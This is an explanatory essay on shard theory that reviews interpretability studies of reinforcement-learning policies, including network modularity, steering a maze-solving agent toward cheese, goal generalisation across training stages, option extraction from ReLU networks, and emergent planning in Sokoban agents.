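The merged robots are good evidence that an agent can behave differently in different contexts without a separate selector. Rudin and colleagues' robot receives no terrain label and still climbs boxes and crosses rubble. But engineers separated its behavior into nine skills by training an expert on each terrain, then used the experts to teach the student. The simple network in Mai and colleagues' comparison had no such teachers, and it failed almost completely on stairs. So a single network can hold many context-dependent behaviors, but it may fail to learn some when it has to learn them all at once.

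Without a selector, each influence also has to contain its own test for when to act. If ANYmal's selector were removed and all five skills added their commands together at every step, the crouching skill would push the robot down in front of every box. It was trained on tables and some rough ground, never on boxes that it should leave alone. A shard that formed in a narrow set of situations would have the same problem until the agent met situations where responding too broadly reduced its reward.

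Hoeller and colleagues could correct a bad choice of skill by retraining only the selector. Correcting a shard requires changing the influence itself, along with anything else that shares its weights. Removal differs in a similar way. A user can delete an instruction file without changing the rest of the agent. But to remove the getting-up skill from Haarnoja and colleagues' soccer robot, a researcher would first have to find the weights responsible for it, and some of those weights may also keep the robot upright when it walks.

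## Looking for modules inside trained networks

Checking directly whether separate influences form in a flat policy that nobody divided requires looking inside the trained network. Researchers have done this for several small agents, most of which move around grids. They found recognizable parts, but these often don't match rewards or goals in the way shard theory suggests.

### Separate parts, one circuit or a continuum

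Beren Millidge, who has a background in reinforcement learning and computational neuroscience, made a best guess at what shard theory implies about a network. He suggested that shards are loosely coupled, fairly independent subnetworks, each of which produces some behavior that reward has strengthened. A subnetwork becomes active in situations like those where it earned reward, and the active subnetworks compete to determine the action.

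Millidge pointed out that a network could instead interpret the situation first, settle on something abstract such as "eat the lollipop", and only then translate this into muscle movements. Such a network might contain competing interpretations of a scene but no competing behaviors. Alternatively, a network's circuits could all be so tightly coupled that dividing them into shards would be meaningless, and every reward would slightly change the probability of everything. He called this the "one-big-circuit" view.

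Millidge thought the evidence was mixed. In InceptionV1, a network that recognizes images, dog detectors build on fur detectors, which build on curve detectors, and most features depend on many features in the layer below. In language models, researchers had isolated some circuits that seemed more independent, though they understood those models less well. He knew of almost no studies of the insides of reasonably large networks trained by policy gradients.

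Pope's own account is less tidy than Millidge's reconstruction. Pope noted that one can draw a boundary around any set of a network's weights and call it an agent without changing how the network learns. The boundary matters only if the weights inside it specialize. His example is a three-layer network that gets rewards for solving math problems, helping people and manipulating people. If each layer handled one of these and training changed only the layer responsible, the math layer would never come to value anything to do with people. Real specialization is much weaker and credit assignment is noisy, so Pope expects a continuous distribution of possible internal agents, and he calls its dense regions shards.

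This picture is hard to refute because any uneven distribution has some regions that are denser than others, so a test needs a baseline for how much clustering to expect by chance. If the picture is right, there may also be no exact answer to whether juice and lollipops make one shard or two.

The three views predict different results when a researcher damages part of a network. If shards are separable, one behavior should disappear while the others remain intact. If the network is one entangled circuit, all behaviors should get worse together. If Pope is right, one behavior should degrade most and others should degrade somewhat.

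### Measuring how modular a network is

In 2021, Daniel Filan and colleagues measured how well neural networks split into groups of neurons with strong connections within groups and weak connections between them. Trained networks were usually easier to split than untrained ones, and often easier to split than networks with the same weights in shuffled positions. Pope's picture requires some clustering beyond chance, but a cluster of neurons doesn't have to do anything recognizable.

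In the same year, Róbert Csordás and colleagues looked for modules by function. They froze a trained network and learned which weights they could switch off while it still performed one chosen part of its task, which left a subnetwork for that part. A network that had to add two separate pairs of numbers used largely separate weights for the two sums, although one set could have done both. This is closer to shards than to one shared circuit, because the network learned the same computation separately for each context. But these networks learned from examples with correct answers, not from reward.

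Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, studied reinforcement learning policies. They measured how separate a module is by its isolation:

isolation = W_int / (W_int + W_ext)

Here W_int is the total size of the weights inside the module, and W_ext is the total size of the weights that connect it to the rest of the network. A module with W_int = 30 and W_ext = 10 has an isolation of 0.75.

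Soligo and colleagues trained policies with two hidden layers of 32 neurons each. In one task, the agent had to reach a goal on a 4×4 grid while avoiding three moving obstacles. They also used a three-dimensional version of this task, and another task in which the agent had to go to the correct one of two keys. The researchers gave every neuron a position, penalized long, strong connections during training, and occasionally moved neurons to shorten the important connections. As they raised the penalty, the networks separated into modules.

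Each module controlled movement along one axis. Disabling one module in the three-dimensional task reduced forward and backward moves by 83 percent, and disabling a module in the key task reduced up and down moves by 95 percent. When Soligo and colleagues disabled a module in the obstacle tasks, the agent succeeded less often, but the share of its actions that ended in failure did not rise. This is roughly what one would expect if the modules were separable.

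When modules emerged, the agent's return was lower than without the penalty, by 11.4 percent in the obstacle task, 12.5 percent in its three-dimensional version and 0.8 percent in the key task. Ordinary training optimizes return without this penalty, so it doesn't push a network to separate its parts this much.

The modules divided the task by axis of movement rather than by purpose. A shard theorist might have hoped for one module that approaches the goal and another that avoids obstacles. A split by axis needs fewer connections because the network receives each object's coordinates relative to the agent, and an object's horizontal position mostly matters for horizontal moves. In the key task, both modules needed information about which key was the right one, and both used it however high the penalty was. The agent was rewarded only for reaching its target, so by Turner and Pope's definition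 both modules may belong to a single shard.

### The maze and the cheese

Turner's main evidence for shards comes from a network that Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained, along with 14 similar ones, to find a piece of cheese in randomly generated mazes. The network has 3.5 million weights. It receives an image of the maze and either moves in one of four directions or does nothing. Reaching the cheese brings a reward of 10 and ends the attempt. During the network's 200 million training steps, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5×5 block of squares in the top-right corner.

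In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), supervised by Turner, put the cheese in other places. In some mazes the network went to the cheese, in others it headed for the top-right corner instead, and sometimes it reached neither.

The study used about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner separate at some square, called the decision square. Always predicting that the network would reach the cheese was right 71.4 percent of the time, while a statistical model using three distances was right 82.4 percent of the time. The distances were the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the distance from the decision square to the cheese, measured both in steps and in a straight line. The network was less likely to go to the cheese when any of these distances was larger.

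Straight-line distance from the decision square is the most interesting of the three for shard theory. Because the mazes have no loops, an agent that only compared the lengths of routes would have no use for it. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing cheese nearby activates the pursuit of cheese. But leaving this distance out lowered the model's accuracy only to 81.7 percent. When they repeated the analysis on 13 networks trained with different cheese regions, a greater distance made the pursuit of cheese less likely in nine, had no effect in three and made it more likely in one.

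Mini and colleagues next looked at a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to the maze. By inspecting the channels, they found 11 whose high values followed the cheese. To test these channels, they ran the network on a second maze and copied their values into its run on the first. In 200 mazes, this changed the most likely move at the decision square 40 percent of the time when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and 11 percent of the time when it was in the same place.

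A broader measurement gave weaker evidence that the channels carry only the cheese's location. Averaged over all squares of 30 mazes, copying in the channels' activations from a random maze changed the action probabilities by 1.26 percent, compared with 0.88 percent when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. The second number should be close to zero if the channels carried only the cheese's location. It was 70 percent as large as the first, so they probably carry other information too. Doing the same with 11 other channels chosen at random changed the probabilities by about 0.5 to 0.6 percent.

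### Steering the network

When Mini and colleagues changed one value in channel 55 to 5.5, out of 32,768 values they could have changed, the network often went to the matching part of the maze as if there were cheese there. To measure this effect, they removed the real cheese and took the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct move on the way to a target square. Averaged over all squares of 13×13 mazes, this was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels.

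These are probabilities per step. If every move on a ten-step route had a probability of 0.647, the agent would follow the whole route about 1.3 percent of the time, compared with about 2.6 percent at 0.695. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network also tracks cheese outside these 11 channels. The edits worked worst for squares far from the path to the top-right corner.

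They also made a "cheese vector" by taking the difference between the network's activations on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it. Subtracting this vector made the network much less likely to head for the cheese. A similar vector for the top-right corner made it more likely to head for the corner. Applying both changes at once produced both effects, which surprised Mini and colleagues because they had thought the changes might interfere.

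Separable shards would predict this result, since one behavior disappears and the agent still finds its way through the maze. But the edit may have removed only the information that there is cheese in a particular place, leaving any general tendency to seek cheese intact. In many mazes, subtracting the cheese vector had the same effect as hiding the cheese, and a cheese vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its old position.

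### Two goals, or one policy with two inputs?

Turner thinks the network has several goals, each made up of smaller circuits, and that the situation determines which goal is active. For example, he points out that editing channel 42 has a different effect from editing channel 55. He wrote that his team had looked for shards and that he thought they had found them. When a reader objected that words such as "motivations" were too vague to test, Turner replied that one could still grade his predictions, including one that the policy would sometimes go to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

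A much simpler policy, a formula with two terms, would pass the same test and behave as if it had two context-dependent goals. Suppose that, at a decision square, the logit for moving toward the cheese is 4 − 0.5d, where d is the number of steps to the cheese, and the logit for moving toward the corner is always 2. The agent moves toward the cheese with probability 0.73 when it is two steps away and 0.12 when it is eight steps away. Hiding the cheese stops it from attracting the agent, and a false cheese signal draws the agent to an empty square. Raising the corner's logit and removing the cheese's at the same time combines the effects of the two changes.

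A shard theorist could answer that the two terms are the shards, since each raises the probability of some moves and one of them depends on context. This fits the idea of a bid as an added logit. But on this reading, any policy that responds to more than one feature of its situation has shards, so finding them in the maze network is unsurprising.

The network differs from the formula in one respect. Changing a logit in the formula works in both directions, but adding the cheese vector didn't make the network seek cheese more, and subtracting the corner vector didn't make it seek the corner less. The first result could occur because a feature had already reached its maximum effect. Neither result requires the network to have separate goals.

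Evidence for shards would have to show that cheese-seeking and corner-seeking use different computations. The edits to channel 55 suggest that the two partly share a computation. Writing a new location into the channel sends the agent there by a sensible route, as if a shared circuit finds the path to whatever target it is given. This is close to Millidge's first alternative, in which a network decides what to do and then works out the movements. Mini and colleagues call the network's goal representations "redundant, distributed, and retargetable". The first two properties fit Pope's dense regions better than they fit separable subnetworks.

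The number of goals is also unclear. Every reward in training came from reaching cheese near the top-right corner, so the same events strengthened the tendencies to seek cheese and to go to the corner. Turner counts two goals, but by Turner and Pope's definition, the network could have one shard with a cheese subshard and a corner subshard.

### Agents with a longer reward history

A network trained on a single kind of reward is a poor place to look for several shards. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object with a particular color and shape in 8×8 mazes, then trained some of them on a second object. Afterward, they tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects. Training had never rewarded a choice between two objects, so it did not require the agents' choices to be consistent.

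Brown and Young asked whether each agent behaved as if it gave every object a score, with

P(A over B) = σ(score(A) − score(B))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. If an agent picks A over B 73 percent of the time and B over C 73 percent of the time, it should pick A over C 88 percent of the time. The fitted scores correctly predicted which object the agent would pick more often in 89.7 percent of the pairs that Brown and Young had held back.

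A single policy that scores objects by their features would behave this way, and so would a set of shards if each had a fixed strength whenever its object was in view. The result counts against shards whose strength depends heavily on which other object is present. It doesn't rule out shards whose strength depends on other context, such as distance, because Brown and Young recorded only which object the agent reached first in 100 random mazes.

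The scores depended on training history, which is better evidence for shard theory. After a second stage of training, agents still valued features of their first goal, even when the second goal lacked them. An influence that switches on only in its own context should survive the second stage, because the first goal's context was mostly missing then. A simple theory that agents pursue whatever they were last trained to pursue would not predict this.

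But the influences also affected one another's growth. When the two goals shared a feature, agents came to value it more strongly, and they valued the second goal's new feature much less than they otherwise would have. The policy gradient rule may explain this. If an agent already heads for crosses 95 percent of the time and must now learn to seek red crosses, the factor 1 − π(a|s) in the weight update is 0.05, compared with 0.5 for an agent that starts at even odds, so the weight from "red" would initially grow a tenth as fast. Brown and Young also found that training on one feature could raise or lower the value of another, which in Pope's terms means that the dense regions overlap.

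Brown and Young predicted these effects by replacing the network with a few variables that describe an agent's preferences and simulating how reward would change them at each stage of training. The method fit the agents' preferences well and extended to kinds of training it hadn't been fitted to. Like shard theory, it addresses how reward history determines what an agent goes after, but it doesn't assume that the network contains separable parts.

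### Turning a network into options

*Unveiling Options with Neural Decomposition* (Alikhasi and Lelis, 2024) extracts options from a network that wasn't designed to be divided. The method uses the fact that many networks consist of ReLU units, which output their weighted input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For any input, each unit is either on or off. Once we know which units are on, the whole network reduces to a single weighted sum of its inputs.

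Their example has two inputs, two hidden units and two possible actions:

h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ + 1)

h₂ = max(0, −2x₁ − x₂ + 1)

P(first action) = σ(−h₁ + h₂ + 1)

We can rewrite this as a tree that splits first on whether h₁ is on, then on whether h₂ is on. Each of the four endpoints has its own formula. For example, the probability is σ(−2x₁ − x₂) if only h₁ is on and σ(−4x₁ − 2x₂ + 1) if both are on.

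Each subtree is itself a policy. The subtree where h₁ is off, for example, acts as if h₁ were off for every input. Each hidden unit can be left alone, held on or held off, so a network with one layer of d hidden units has 3ᵈ sub-policies, or nine in the example. A layer of 32 units would have about 1.9 quadrillion, so Alikhasi and Lelis used small networks and tested every sub-policy.

The method turns a sub-policy into an option by running it for a fixed number of steps. It then chooses options that would help an agent acting at random on tasks the method has already solved. It measures this help with the Levin loss, which is the number of steps in a successful sequence divided by the probability that the agent picks that sequence. If a solution takes 12 steps and the agent has three actions, the loss is 12 × 3¹² ≈ 6.4 million. If one extra option covers ten consecutive steps, the agent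 needs only three decisions among four choices, and the loss falls to 12 × 4³ = 768. An option that covers nothing useful raises the loss to about 201 million, because it adds a wrong choice at every step. The algorithm keeps adding the most helpful option until no option lowers the loss.

Alikhasi and Lelis trained networks on three small grids with a single wall, then used the resulting options in three versions of a 19×19 grid with four rooms. The options helped most when the agent had to travel between rooms that weren't next to each other, where only the agent with these options learned the best policy. Standard PPO, a flat policy gradient method, did not learn a good policy in any of the three versions within the same number of steps. In one successful run, the options reduced the number of decisions from 39 to 10.

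In the second set of tasks, the agent had to enter a short code of actions to move one square. On a 3×3 grid, most methods learned about equally fast. On a 6×6 grid, the agent with the extracted options learned faster than all the others. It also beat a version that used whole trained policies as options, so the extracted parts were more reusable than the complete policies.

Alikhasi and Lelis write that options can occur naturally in such networks, but their method does not require the original network to have used the options it selects. The method chooses sub-policies because they help with other tasks, and sets the length of each option by search. In the two-unit example, the network never follows the sub-policy with both units off, because h₁ is off only when 2x₁ + x₂ is −1 or less, and h₂ is off only when that sum is 1 or more. Any policy can already be divided in many ways, and the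 decomposition adds many more candidates.

The tree describes the network exactly in one respect. For any input, the network computes the formula at one of the tree's endpoints. Every ReLU network, including an untrained one, is therefore a collection of simple policies, each active in its own region of inputs. Because every ReLU network has "contextually activated computations", finding them can't be evidence that reward has produced shards. A shard theorist needs evidence that particular rewards strengthened particular groups of these computations.

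### Planning in Sokoban agents

The puzzle game Sokoban is a good place to look for the kind of planner that shards are supposed to influence. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets and can't pull them, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced an agent that plays it well without any built-in simulator of the game. Its network has memory and three layers, all of which run three times before each move.

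In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers to predict, from the network's activations at a square, which way the agent would next push a box off that square. The classifiers did far better than similar ones given only the board. The predicted pushes formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Giving the agent five extra steps of computation before it moved made these plans more accurate.

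To test whether the agent used the plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a longer one. They then changed the activations so that the network represented the short route as one it would never take and the first square of the long route as one it would. With this change in the third layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8 percent of attempts, compared with 27.8 percent after random changes of similar size. In levels where the route was for a box, the figures were 80.6 and 4.1 percent.

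In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied another network of the same design and found they could read its plan directly. Of the 96 channels in its three layers, 59 represented future movement, often in one direction. If a "right" channel is highly active at a square, a box there will be pushed right. When they erased what these channels had stored from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 percent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 percent, and doing it to 37 randomly chosen movement channels lowered it by 41.3 percent.

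Taufeeque and colleagues also worked out how the plan forms. Some weights respond to boxes and targets by starting short path segments. Others extend the segments square by square, forward from boxes and backward from targets. Walls produce negative values, which can spread back along a path and cancel it. When two paths lead out of the same square in different directions, the channels for those directions inhibit each other until only the strongest stays active. In one level, the researchers deleted the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, and both plans stayed active. They found the same mechanism in four other trained networks.

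This is a learned rule for settling conflicts, which shard theory lacks. It is close to "the strongest bid wins", but the competing options are directions to push a box from one square rather than complete plans. A separate set of long-term channels is not subject to this competition, so the network can keep a plan for one box while it moves another through the same square. This provides some of the persistence that Turner and Pope's planner is supposed to provide.

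The channels are much easier to label than Millidge's one-big-circuit view suggests, and only 21 of the 96 had no clear interpretation. But they divide by direction and time horizon, and the same "right" channels are used for every box and target. The design encourages this sharing, since a convolutional network applies the same weights at every square. Damaging the channels hurts planning in general, not the pursuit of one thing. A network can apparently be one coordinated circuit and still have parts that people can understand, so finding understandable parts doesn't show whether they are shards.

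One finding does support shard theory's view of reward. Reward in Sokoban includes a penalty of 0.1 per step. Training on this reward strengthened a process that usually saves steps, but the path channels don't represent the penalty. The network tends to take short routes because a short path connects a box to a target sooner and then suppresses competing paths. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent choose the longer of two paths.

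Bush and colleagues examined checkpoints from the first 50 million training steps and found that the agent's plans became readable at about the same time that it began to benefit from extra thinking. If planners grow out of reflexes, as Turner and Pope propose, earlier checkpoints should contain simpler responses, such as pushing a box that is already next to a target, and training should gradually link them together. The correlation in timing can't show whether this happened.
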